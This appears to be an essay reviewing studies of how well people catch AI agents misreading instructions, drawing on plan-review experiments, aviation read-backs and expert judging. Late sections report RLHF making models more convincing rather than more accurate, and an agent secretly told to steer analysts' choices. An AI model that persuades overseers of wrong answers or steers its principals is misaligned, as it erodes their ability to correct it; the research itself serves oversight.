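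Reviewers could catch these faults only by foreseeing how the software would turn text into actions. The experiment is good evidence that people are bad at this, even when they find the plan easy to read, but much weaker evidence about whether they would notice that an agent had misunderstood them. The faults are also dated, since many agents can take several actions to complete one step, as the researchers acknowledge.

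The flight task comes closer to a misreading, but here the scoring favored trust. The instruction mentions an important meeting next Wednesday, then asks for a flight from London to Amsterdam tomorrow morning and a return flight tomorrow night. Unless tomorrow is that Wednesday, either the trip has nothing to do with the meeting or one of the dates is wrong. A human assistant would ask about the dates. The agent's plan books both flights for tomorrow, and the researchers rated it 5. Of the people who couldn't edit the plan, 13% and 16% distrusted it. The formula marked them as wrong, although some of them may have been the most careful readers in the study.

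It is impossible to determine which date the traveller meant, because participants checked the plan against a text from a dataset, not a real traveller's request. Someone delegating their own task would know when their meeting was, so they should be better at catching this kind of error, at least if they read the date. The alarm plan raises a similar doubt about the scoring. Its first heading is "Set the alarm for every day", but the line below limits the alarm to Monday to Friday, so a participant could reasonably object to the heading.

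The score also didn't match the question, because participants were asked whether the plan would lead to a correct outcome, but the formula compared their answers with the quality of the plan. For the credit-card task, He and colleagues write in an appendix that the agent cannot complete the task correctly without the missing step, yet they report a correct result in 78% of fully automatic runs. People who trusted that plan got a score of zero for a prediction that was usually right. For the trip to Japan, the 81% who trusted the plan counted as well calibrated, although the automatic result was wrong 94% of the time.

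The currency plan is therefore the only case in which a fault in the plan made failure certain for everyone who couldn't edit it. The 80% to 89% who trusted it are the most reliable figures in the study. But these people weren't approving the plan, because the agent went ahead whatever they answered. The stakes were also small, with a bonus of five pence for each good plan and each correct result. Someone exchanging their own savings might check the plan more carefully.

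### Planning together with the agent

In that experiment, users received a finished plan. Other researchers have built systems in which the user and the agent work on the plan together, often called *co-planning*. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental Microsoft agent that browses the web, writes code and handles files. The user can edit the plan, and the agent doesn't start until the user accepts it, as in the plan modes of coding agents.

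The paper's example is a request for a Surface laptop charger. The agent might reasonably plan to look on Amazon, while the user knows that the official charger is sold only on Microsoft's site. The request was clear, but that knowledge becomes relevant only once the user sees the plan.

Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use the system for an hour each. Seven edited plans before accepting them, usually to add their preferences. So people do use a plan to bring the agent closer to what they want, which participants working from a supplied text had no reason to do. The sessions don't show how often people missed a conflict between a plan and their wishes. One participant said they were "quite lenient on the plans" because the tool was new to them and they couldn't yet picture what it would do with a given step. Three others doubted how the agent was working but trusted its output anyway.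 One of them saw it taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website, said this defeated the point, and let it continue.

The same paper reports a much more encouraging result on 162 questions from GAIA, a test for general-purpose agents. The system answered 30.3% correctly by itself and 51.9% with feedback from a simulated user. This user was a second language model, which the researchers had given a human-written plan for solving each question. The result therefore estimates how much correct feedback helps, but not how often people would provide it.

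*Cocoa* (2024) extends co-planning for scientists who keep their notes in a shared document. The scientist highlights a question, and the agent proposes several plans to choose from. The scientist can edit the chosen plan like any bulleted list and assign each step to the agent or to themselves. When the agent reaches a step assigned to the scientist, it has to wait.

Both features could help with misread intent. Users comparing two plans side by side may see a choice they would miss in a single plan, and a person who has to carry out step two will probably notice if it makes no sense. Another feature could work against this. If the user changes a step so much that the later ones no longer fit, the system replaces those steps, so correcting one guess creates new guesses to review. The laboratory study of Cocoa compared it with an ordinary chat interface, with 16 researchers as participants.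 It covered ease of use, control, usefulness and which steps people wanted to keep for themselves, but not how often they caught mistakes in a plan.

### Decisions that come after the plan

Some misreadings of a task can't appear in a plan because the agent hasn't yet reached the point where it has to guess. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how the 12 users of Magentic-UI checked its work. One task was to find out how much a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer.

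The most common cause was that the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. This happened six times. Three of the users noticed, but none reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two users noticed that. The agent had prompted one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

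The assumption about residency is a good example of misread intent. The instruction didn't specify where the family lived, so the agent made an assumption, and its answer looked complete. A user who had approved the step "find the ticket prices" couldn't have known that it would involve this assumption. These users all worked at a large technology company and were familiar with agents, so inexperience doesn't explain much of the problem.

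What counted as an error also changed. Ticket prices varied by day, and the three users who noticed this wanted to handle it in different ways, such as taking the average or the highest price. In a different task, one of these three saw that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided that five were enough. A researcher scoring such sessions has to decide whether to count this as a missed error or as a change in what the user wanted.

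In a second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 people, eight of them from the first study, to judge answers that the agent had already produced. Each person saw the agent's work in three formats. People caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the steps, 52% with a written summary that linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They accepted 83% to 100% of the right answers. The ranking is tentative because each catch rate comes from about two dozen judgements and each format came with different questions.

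Six participants who accepted a wrong answer explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps it followed from the plan "seem logical". This is a poor basis for approving a result, but it is almost the only one a plan offers, because a plan shown in advance describes only the process. A reviewer who checks that the steps are logical will catch an incompetent plan but miss a competent plan for a slightly different task from the one requested.

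Plans may nevertheless reduce errors without making people better at spotting them. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised agents on live websites under four arrangements, some of which relied on plans. The agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based arrangements, but people's success at correcting such actions once they were visible did not improve to the same degree. Whether people stepped in depended on whether they could recognise that a risky moment called for their judgement, and not only on which controls they had.

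Settling on a plan may reduce errors by limiting what the agent does, whether or not the user has read the plan carefully. If so, a company could add a planning step, see fewer errors and wrongly conclude that its users had become good reviewers.

People may also fail to notice that an agent is misbehaving. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed.

### A comparison with finished code

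Reviewing completed work should be easier than reviewing a plan, because the reviewer can try it out. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how well people review code written by an agent. The 36 participants could all program in Python, and each used an agent to write six short functions from a list of requirements. In two tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual case. Participants had been warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

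Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 solutions in which they missed the defect. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so a user's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have checked properly.

The catch rate is three times the 13% for the flawed plans in the experiment by He and colleagues, but the two studies differ too much for the ratio to mean much. The reviewers in this study could run the code, had some relevant skill, and were looking for violations of requirements they could reread at any time. Knowledge of the subject seems to help reviewers more than experience with AI. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents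 made no measurable difference, and He and colleagues likewise found no link between people's experience with language models and how well they judged plans.

People spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes) as on those where they didn't (5.8 minutes). These times include the repair itself, so they don't show that slower reviewers catch more. Sixteen participants fixed one hidden defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking as more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect. But they gave that rating afterwards, when finding the defect may itself have made them feel thorough.

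Visible failures seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. Some tasks contained an obvious defect that made the automatic checks fail. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came directly after one of these, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. Participants also improved from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. Practice may account for part of that gain. People who approve plans at work seldom get such a report, and they may see dozens of sound plans between one misread plan and the next.

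## Studies of whether people notice a wrong restatement of what they said

Unlike most participants in the plan experiments, people who check a restatement of their own instruction know what they meant. But they can catch a misreading only if it changes the restatement, and an agent may write the same restatement whether or not it has understood the instruction.

### When a restatement can reveal a misreading

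Suppose a manager tells an agent to "clean up the old customer records". She wants it to move them to an archive where staff can still look them up, but the agent could reasonably think she wants them deleted permanently. She puts the chance that it understands her that way at one in four, so the odds of deletion against archiving are 1 to 3.

The agent then restates the instruction. How far this should shift her odds depends on how likely the agent was to choose those words under each reading. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence,

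new odds = old odds × (chance of this wording if the agent plans to delete ÷ chance of this wording if it plans to archive).

The table works this out for four possible restatements, using invented chances.

| Restatement | Chance of this wording if it plans to delete | Chance if it plans to archive | New odds of deletion | Probability of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Clean up the old customer records" | 40% | 40% | 1 to 3 | 25% |
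| "Remove 4,200 old customer records from the active database" | 20% | 15% | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| "Permanently delete 4,200 customer records" | 20% | 0.1% | 200 to 3 | 98.5% |
| "Move 4,200 customer records to the archive" | 0.1% | 20% | 1 to 600 | 0.2% |

"Clean up the old customer records" is an accurate restatement, but the manager can't tell from it whether the agent plans to archive the records, as she intended, or delete them. The agent would be equally likely to repeat her phrase in either case. It would hardly ever write "permanently delete" if it planned to archive them, so those words would make her almost certain that it had misread her.

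"Remove 4,200 old customer records from the active database" looks specific, but it barely changes her odds of noticing that the agent has confused archiving with deleting, since both remove records from the active database. The number does help her notice a misreading of "old". If she meant the 900 or so customers who have ordered nothing for five years, 4,200 is far too many.

So the test of a restatement is whether the agent would have written something different if it had misread the instruction. If it wouldn't, paying attention can't help. The reviewer sees the same text in both cases and will reject wrong restatements exactly as often as right ones, which makes the catch rate *C* equal to the false rejection rate *F*. In practice, some misreadings change the restatement and others don't. If a share *s* of them do, and the reviewer catches a share *r* of those, then

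*C* = *s* × *r* + (1 − *s*) × *F*.

If half of the misreadings are visible, a reviewer who catches 80% of those and rejects 2% of everything else catches 41% of all misreadings. Perfect attention would raise that only to 51%.

To apply the test, the manager has to imagine the reading she didn't intend. If she doesn't think of deletion, "clean up" won't seem vague to her.

### Why people miss the ambiguity in their own words

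Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, tested how well people can judge whether a listener has understood them. Participants said ambiguous sentences aloud, trying to convey one meaning, then estimated the listener's understanding. A typical sentence in this line of research is "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle", which could mean that either of them is riding. Participants consistently overestimated how often listeners understood them.

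Keysar told the University of Chicago Chronicle that speakers who had been warned about the problem still thought their intonation had made their meaning clear. Speakers overestimated how clear they had been more often when the ambiguity was in a sentence's grammar than when it was in a single word. Henly attributed this difference to people realising that intonation can't show which meaning of a word they intend.

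Instructions to agents contain both kinds of ambiguity. "Clean up" is an ambiguous phrase, while "delete the backups and logs older than thirty days" has ambiguous grammar. An agent might delete all the backups or only the old ones, depending on whether it applies the age limit to both items. If Henly is right, people are more likely to overlook the ambiguous grammar. But people can't use intonation when they type an instruction, and the experiment doesn't show whether this makes them more realistic about how clear they are or just gives the reader less information.

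Keysar and Henly also included overhearers, who knew what the speaker meant but weren't trying to convey it. The overhearers did not systematically overestimate how well the speaker had done. So knowing the intended meaning isn't enough to produce the error, and something about trying to express it seems to matter. The Chicago Maroon quotes the researchers as saying that "the very attempt to communicate contains the seeds of miscommunication." The result suggests that a colleague who knows what the principal wants might judge the wording of an instruction better than the principal can, although the experiment didn't test instructions to a machine.

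Hospital interns showed the same overconfidence when handing their patients over to the next shift. For 60% of the patients, the incoming intern failed to identify the information the departing intern considered most important, yet both thought the handover had gone well. Speakers overestimate how well they communicate even more with close friends than with strangers.

In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026), Italian speakers overestimated their understanding of a speaker's intent more when listening to Spanish than to Northern Jiangsu Chinese, while Mandarin speakers did the opposite. The closer language made people more confident, which accounted for the larger overestimate. A principal reading a restatement is in the listener's position. The effect may extend from related languages to phrases borrowed from the principal, but that is a guess. If it does, the least informative restatements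 would be the most reassuring.

These studies measure how confident people are before anyone restates what they said. Looking at a job in which people hear restatements all day can help show how often they catch a wrong one.

### Read-backs in air traffic control

When an air traffic controller gives a pilot an instruction, such as a new altitude, heading or radio frequency, the pilot normally repeats it over the radio. The controller listens to this *read-back* and corrects any mistake. In the terms used for AI agents, the controller is the principal and the read-back is the restatement.

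Researchers working for the US Federal Aviation Administration counted the mistakes on tapes of ordinary radio traffic between controllers and pilots. *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) covered 47 hours from eight centres that handle aircraft between airports. *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) covered 48 hours from eight facilities that handle aircraft approaching and leaving airports. Similar counts exist for airport towers. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) added ten hours from a single centre.

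| Tapes | Instructions | Wrong read-backs | Missed by the controller | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between airports (Cardosi) | 3,576 | 27 | 3 | 89% |
| Airport towers, 1990s | 8,444 | 19 | 7 | 63% |
| Approach and departure (Cardosi and colleagues) | 9,409 | 81 | 32 | 60% |
| Between airports, 2016 (Lennertz and colleagues) | 1,169 | 9 | 2 | 78% |

Pilots rarely got an instruction wrong, and controllers caught about two thirds of the mistakes overall. The figures for single rows are uncertain; with 3 misses in 27, for example, the true miss rate between airports could plausibly be anything from 2% to 29%. Even so, controllers near airports clearly missed a larger share. The recordings can't show why, though Cardosi and colleagues note that catching errors is harder when controllers have other duties at the same time.

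A catch rate of 60% is still higher than in most of the experiments with AI agents, even though errors were much rarer here. A controller on the approach tapes gave about 116 instructions for every wrong read-back. Controllers have training and experience, and they hear the read-back seconds after giving the instruction.

On the approach tapes, controllers overlooked 3 of 14 wrong altitudes and 5 of 21 wrong radio frequencies, but 16 of 29 wrong headings and 5 of 10 wrong speeds. Cardosi and colleagues suggest that controllers assign the same altitudes and frequencies routinely, so a wrong one may stand out. If so, people should be better at catching misreadings of an instruction they give every week than of one they are giving for the first time. That would be a problem for reviewing agents' plans, because agents are especially attractive for unfamiliar jobs.

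One controller told a pilot to fly heading 310 and reduce speed to 210. The pilot read back "three ten on the speed, two ten on the heading", and the controller did not correct it. The pilot had repeated both numbers but swapped them. A long restatement can likewise contain all the principal's words but have one in the wrong place, and a reader who checks only that each item is there will not catch the error.

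In another exchange from the tapes that Cardosi studied, a pilot read back a speed of 200 knots as 300 and also got the air-pressure setting wrong. The controller corrected the pressure setting, which came last, but missed the speed. Catching one error evidently doesn't mean that someone has checked the rest. This matters when interpreting the plan experiments, in which many people edited a plan without fixing its main fault.

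Pilots made errors more often when reading back long instructions. On the approach tapes, messages with four or more pieces of information made up 26% of the read-backs but 51% of the errors. The error rate rose from 0.7% for one piece of information to 3.6% for five, then fell to 0.7% for six, though that last figure comes from only two errors. *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2009), which used later recordings from 2006, also found more read-back errors once a message covered two or more topics, such as an altitude and a speed. It recommends at most three topics per message. These figures measure how often pilots read instructions back wrongly, not how often controllers noticed, but they suggest that longer requests produce more errors to catch.

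### What the tape counts leave out

The results depend heavily on what counts as a mistake. Prinzo and colleagues scored instructions almost word by word and classed about 71% of pilots' responses as faulty, mostly because the pilot had left something out. Cardosi's error rate covers only cases where the pilot said something different from the controller. Chen, Kopald and colleagues (2017), in *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition*, mention another study of approach control that reported errors in 6% of read-backs and found that controllers missed 92% of those errors. They think a difference in method may explain the gap. Controllers probably ignore many omissions they consider harmless, so a researcher who counts every omission as an error will conclude that controllers miss nearly all errors.

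Researchers scoring agents' restatements will face the same problem. A restatement always leaves something out, and a principal who approves it may have missed the omission or may not care about it. The share of omissions that principals catch means little unless the researcher has established which ones would have led to the wrong result.

The tape counts also include only mistakes that pilots said aloud. Pilots gave a full read-back to 60% of the instructions on the approach tapes and a partial one to 26%. Some of the rest got only a "roger", which a pilot can say even after mishearing the instruction. An agent's plan that says "I will clean up the old customer records" can hide a misunderstanding in the same way. Full read-backs have since become more common. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix found them in more than 82% of cases on approach tapes from 2004.

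The two en route studies also don't report how often controllers challenged a correct read-back. Without this false rejection rate, nobody can calculate controllers' sensitivity, *d′*, and compare it with the laboratory results. Their sensitivity is probably high, since a controller who often challenged correct read-backs would quickly clog the radio frequency.

### Silence taken as approval

The tapes show how often errors go uncorrected, but not what the people involved were thinking. Incident reports contain people's accounts of their own mistakes. *Human Factors in Aviation Operations* (Monan, 1988) analyzes 417 of these reports for NASA, 332 from flight crews and 85 from controllers. More than half involved an aircraft at the wrong altitude. The reports can't give an error rate because, as *An Analysis of Tower (Ground) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* points out, they are a biased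 sample that includes only cases in which something went wrong.

Pilots who had misheard an instruction repeatedly complained that they had read it back and the controller hadn't corrected them. They treated the controller's silence as confirmation, and a typical account was "No challenge from controller, so we climbed." Monan found this surprising because pilots are usually suspicious of relying on people outside the cockpit. One less trusting pilot wrote that "I could read back my social security number" without most controllers questioning it.

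Controllers often didn't know they had missed a pilot's wrong read-back until investigators played the tape. Their reports were mostly about keeping aircraft apart, and many seemed to think a wrong altitude was unimportant until it brought two aircraft too close together. So while pilots relied on controllers to catch read-back mistakes, some controllers were relying on radar to show where the aircraft went.

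In the most worrying cases, the pilots already had doubts. One crew thought it was too early to descend to 6,000 feet and talked it over, but they descended without asking because the controller hadn't contradicted their read-back. An agent that is unsure between two readings of an instruction can get into the same position, even though asking would take it and the principal a few seconds. It states its best guess as if it were settled, the principal approves it without noticing that there was a choice, and the agent then proceeds as though the principal had made the decision.

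Read-backs can also fail when the controller says something other than what they meant. Some controllers admitted that they had said the wrong number, heard the pilot repeat it accurately, and still not noticed the mistake. An agent that accurately repeats a badly worded request gives its principal the same last chance to spot the mistake, but the principal may be no more likely to notice it the second time.

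Finally, checking the readback could not have caught the errors of 71 crews, who heard the instruction and read it back correctly but then did not follow it, in many cases because they had mishandled the device that tracks the assigned altitude.

### Commanders and their subordinates

Military orders are closer than altitudes to the instructions people give to agents, because an altitude has one correct value, while a subordinate has to work out what the commander would want in circumstances the order doesn't mention. To help with this, US Army commanders write a statement of intent explaining what the operation has to achieve even if the plan fails.

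A simulation with four active-duty Army battalions tested how well this works. Each battalion commander had a week to write an order, including a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back to him. An investigator then gave all the commanders two invented battlefield reports. In one, the company couldn't carry out its assigned task but could still help achieve the battalion's larger aim. In the other, the company had finished its task easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commander said what he would expect each company to do, the company commanders said what they would do, and the battalion commander compared the answers.

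The battalion commander judged that the company commanders' decisions matched his intent in 17 of 32 cases (53%). The investigator thought this count was too high. In three of the 17 cases, the company commander had reached the right decision by misinterpreting the information. In another three, the decision was substantially different, but the battalion commander accepted it because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". Excluding these six cases leaves 11 matches (34%).

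The back-briefs had therefore not produced a shared understanding that held up when things changed. They may still have helped, but the study had no comparison group without them to show whether they did. The mismatches came from company commanders' tactical mistakes and misjudgments of the information they had, as well as from misread intent. In some cases company commanders and their superiors disagreed about what a standard term meant, so an order to "delay" could be repeated back word for word and still lead to the wrong action. Company commanders had worked for their superiors for between one week and 21 months, and those who had served longer did not match them noticeably better.

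The battalion commanders were fairly good at recognising a mismatch once they saw a concrete decision. They rejected 15 of the 18 decisions that differed substantially from their own. They had two advantages over someone approving an agent's plan. They had already stated the answer they expected, and in the situation they were given, different readings of the order led to different actions.

A principal could create the second advantage by asking about a case the plan doesn't cover. The manager with the customer records might ask, "What will happen if one of these customers calls next month?" An agent that planned to archive the records would answer that staff can look them up, but one that planned to delete them could not say that. She can ask this without having thought of deletion, as long as she thinks of something she will want to do later. This suggestion is an extrapolation from 32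 decisions by soldiers, but it follows directly from the test for an informative restatement.

### Database queries in plain words

Computer systems were restating requests long before agents could carry out whole projects. A common example is a database tool that turns a question in ordinary English into a query, a short program that fetches the answer. Many users can't read the query, so the tool explains it in words.

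Suppose a shop owner asks for "customers who spent more than £1,000 last year". The query might add up all of a customer's orders or look for a single large one, and "last year" might mean the previous calendar year or the past twelve months. An explanation based on the owner's question is likely to repeat "spent more than £1,000 last year", which fits all four combinations. An explanation based on the query itself has to describe what it does, such as "add up each customer's orders since 1 January 2025 and keep the totals above £1,000", so the owner can disagree if they meant something else.

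Some researchers have built tools that explain code in plain language. In 2023, Liu, Sarkar and colleagues tested a spreadsheet tool that translated a language model's code back into a plain instruction, using consistent wording. People who used it better understood what the model could do and how to phrase requests for it. In the same year, Tian, Zhang and colleagues tried breaking a database query into plain-language steps. Users could correct a step directly, and the system changed the query to match.

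Both designs give the user something concrete to disagree with. But learning to phrase requests or repairing a query is different from noticing that a plausible query is wrong. A person who doesn't suspect the query has no reason to edit its steps. The closest evidence on noticing comes from the small study of Microsoft's web agent, in which people caught more wrong answers with a list of requirements and assumptions than with a flowchart. A list of assumptions fits the test for an informative restatement well because it shows where the agent had to choose between interpretations of the request.

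### Fixed phrases and free text

The best available data on how often people catch errors in restatements of their own instructions comes from aviation, but pilots' read-backs are very different from the plans agents write. On the approach tapes, 59% of controllers' messages contained only one or two pieces of information. Most of this information was numbers, and the pilot's reply normally used the same few standard words. A controller can compare "one one thousand" with "one zero thousand" by ear, without considering what the pilot might have meant.

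Even in air traffic control, pilots' read-backs vary more in wording than the rules suggest. Chen and colleagues studied 150 exchanges on the ground frequency at New York's Kennedy airport while designing software to detect wrong read-backs. Pilots reordered items, left some out and used their own phrases, and controllers accepted many of these versions without comment. One pilot left out a right turn in the taxi instructions, presumably because there was no other sensible way to reach the runway. The hard part of designing the software was deciding which differences deserved an alert. If two short radio messages are hard for software to compare, a page of free text will be harder, both for software and for a tired reader.

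An agent's restatement may run to several paragraphs, with only one phrase that reveals the misreading. Its wording usually differs from the request even when the agent has understood perfectly, so a difference in wording is no longer a warning sign. The principal has to interpret each sentence and decide whether it matches what they meant. They do have some advantages over a controller, since they can read the text twice and nobody is waiting on the radio. But the controllers were checking a few numbers they had spoken moments earlier, and it would be optimistic to expect the same catch rates from someone reading an agent's account of a long and loosely worded request.

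Agents could borrow some of the fixed form. For the customer records, a restatement might always give the action, the number of records, the rule for choosing them and whether anyone can undo it, in that order and with a small set of standard verbs. "Archive" or "delete" would then always appear in the same place, and regular users would learn to look there. But a fixed form covers only the ambiguities its designers expected. If the manager mainly wanted the agent to leave customers with open complaints alone, none of the four entries would show that it had not done so.

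## Studies of experts judging proposals made by AI

Specialists often get the job of checking an AI agent's proposals because they are the most likely to spot the flaws. This saves effort only if checking a proposal is easier than producing one. It often is, but the cases where it isn't help explain why knowledgeable people approve plans they would have changed with more thought.

### When checking is easier than producing

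Finding two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but checking that 83 × 97 works takes a few seconds. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems can't be solved quickly, although nobody has proved it.

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, relied on a broader version of this argument in his 2022 essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He argued that reviewing research is usually less work than doing it, so people might be able to supervise AI systems whose work they could not have produced.

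The rule has exceptions even in mathematics. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. Checking is also harder when the question is whether an answer is the best one, not just whether it works. It is easy to add up the length of a round trip through ten cities, but confirming that the trip is the shortest requires ruling out 181,439 other routes, even if a clever method makes it unnecessary to check each one.

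Plans can be hard to review for similar reasons. Some flaws appear only when someone carries out the plan, as when one of Felder and colleagues' interviewees ran into a network rule in another team's wiki. When several answers are defensible, a reviewer looking for mistakes may find none, even if they would have preferred a different answer. A reviewer may also not know that there was an alternative. Someone who has only ever measured a shop's success by its revenue won't question a plan that does the same, even if profit would suit their purpose better.

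### Research proposals before and after someone carried them out

Research proposals are a good test of how well experts judge a plan before anyone acts on it. In 2024, Si, Yang and Hashimoto asked more than 100 natural language processing researchers to write research ideas or review ideas without knowing their source. The reviewers rated ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from the researchers.

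For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them one idea to carry out, which came from either an expert or an AI model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a four-page paper, which other experts reviewed blind. Compared with the scores the ideas had received before they were carried out, scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The model's ideas lost their initial lead, and the experts' ideas scored higher on many of the measures.

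Ratings of effectiveness changed because the reviewers now had results. The fall in novelty ratings is harder to explain, since carrying out an idea doesn't change whether someone has had it before. The full papers may have made it clearer how close the ideas were to existing work, or disappointing results may have lowered the reviewers' opinion of everything else about a project. Either way, the experts' ratings of the proposals poorly predicted what they would think of the finished work, especially when a model had written the proposal.

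The study covered only 43 projects, and the people who carried out the ideas hadn't come up with them. The model also dates from 2024, and newer ones may write better proposals. But anyone approving a plan today has to judge it before it is carried out, as the reviewers who saw only the proposals did.

### Training that rewards approval

Training can make this harder if it rewards models for winning people's approval. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common training method, people judge a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they preferred.

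A model can therefore get more approval by getting more answers right or by making its wrong answers more convincing. Suppose half of its answers are right, and people approve 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Its approval rate is 60%. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, and people now approve 64% of them, the approval rate rises to 72%. The model is no more accurate than before, and people catch only 36% of its wrong answers, down from 60%.

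In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues asked people to judge models' answers to questions about long texts and their solutions to programming problems, within time limits of about three to ten minutes. After training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks, although nobody had set out to train them to mislead. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the questions and 18.3 for the programs.

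The models were small even then, and developers have since relied more on rewards that don't depend on convincing anyone, such as whether code passes its tests. But no automatic test can check whether a plan fits what its principal wanted, so people's approval is still an important signal for misread intent. Later experiments with ready-made models had mixed results on how much persuasive text matters. Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers, while Palod and colleagues found only small differences between kinds of explanation. Neither experiment compared a model before and after training, so they don't show whether Wen and colleagues' result holds for current models.

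### How far experts agree

All of these studies need a way to decide which proposals are good. When there is no automatic test, researchers usually ask experts, whose judgements vary. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) measures how well a judge can choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. It has 92 pairs of proposals, and experts have labelled the better one in each. Baig and colleagues estimate that a person would match the labels 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

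The 77% match rate alone doesn't show how well the experts judge proposals, because people may disagree for different reasons. Suppose one proposal in every pair really is better, and the person and the label are equally reliable and make independent mistakes. If each is right with probability *p*, they match with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which equals 77% when *p* is about 87%. In that case the experts are good judges, and even a perfect judge would match the labels only 87% of the time. But in some pairs neither proposal may be better, and the two may appeal to people with different views about which safety problems matter. That could produce the same match rate.

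The best AI model in the August test matched the labels 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, the margin of error runs from about 50% to 70%, so the model may have been little better than guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and another scored below it. For now, asking a second model to judge a proposal is a weak substitute for asking a specialist.

Experts also rate the same idea differently at different times. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) is based on 7,938 ratings from 63 researchers in six university departments. Each researcher rated the same control idea repeatedly, alongside ideas generated by AI. Their ratings of overall quality had a reliability of about 0.59 to 0.74, where 1 means perfect consistency. The importance they gave to qualities such as originality, feasibility and clarity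 was stable, so they seem to have applied the same standards unevenly.

If an expert approves a proposal on Monday but would have rejected it on Thursday, a researcher can't tell which judgement was the error, so a catch rate has limited meaning for proposals of this kind. To study how an agent influences such judgements, researchers have to change what the agent recommends and see whether the expert's choice changes with it.

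### Fifty analysts and an agent with random preferences

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had fifty specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect, each analyse data with the help of Claude Code. For every important choice, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The participants didn't know this.

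Each played the lead analyst for a fictional farming cooperative with a voluntary advisory service, in which about 40% of members had enrolled. The board was deciding whether to extend or discontinue the service, and would extend it if it raised productivity by roughly 3% to 4%. The board had not said how to measure productivity, so the analysts had to decide that and three other questions of method.

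| Decision | One option | The other option | Analysts who chose what the agent favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating costs | 92% |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count in proportion to production | 90% |
| Comparison | Changes over time in enrolled and other farms | Levels of productivity, with statistical adjustments | 82% |
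| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | All members | 81% |

Such choices can change the answer even when the arithmetic is right. Suppose the advice raises yield per hectare by 6%, but farms that follow it spend 4% more on labour and fertiliser. Yield relative to costs then rises by only about 2% (1.06 ÷ 1.04 ≈ 1.019), so the service passes the board's threshold on the first measure and fails on the second. Or suppose nine small farms improve by 5% and a tenth, which grows half the crop, improves by 1%. The average improvement is 4.6% if every farm counts equally and 3% if farms are weighted by production.

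The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Its hidden instructions were to treat the assigned option as its own view, raise the matter when the analysis reached that point, and make the strongest honest case for the option. It was told not to invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

On average the analysts went with the agent's option 86% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Herdağdelen and colleagues also report the effect as a difference. If *a* is the share of analysts who choose option A when the agent favours A, and *b* the share who choose A when it favours B, then with a fair coin

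share who follow the agent = ½ × [*a* + (1 − *b*)], so *a* − *b* = 2 × (share who follow) − 1.

An 86% rate of following therefore means a difference of 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). If no analyst picked an option just to oppose the agent, the coin flip that set the agent's preference determined about 72% of the choices. The analysts would have made the other 28% the same way whichever option the agent favoured, and half of those matched its preference by chance.

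In 38 cases, an analyst stated a preference before the agent did. Analysts switched 60% of the time when the agent then disagreed, compared with 6% when it agreed. *现实版“思想钢印”* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a case in which the agent reviewed an analyst's plan. The analyst had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing the plan in detail. The agent wrote the code, then argued for changing two of the decisions, and the analyst accepted its recommendation in one short sentence.

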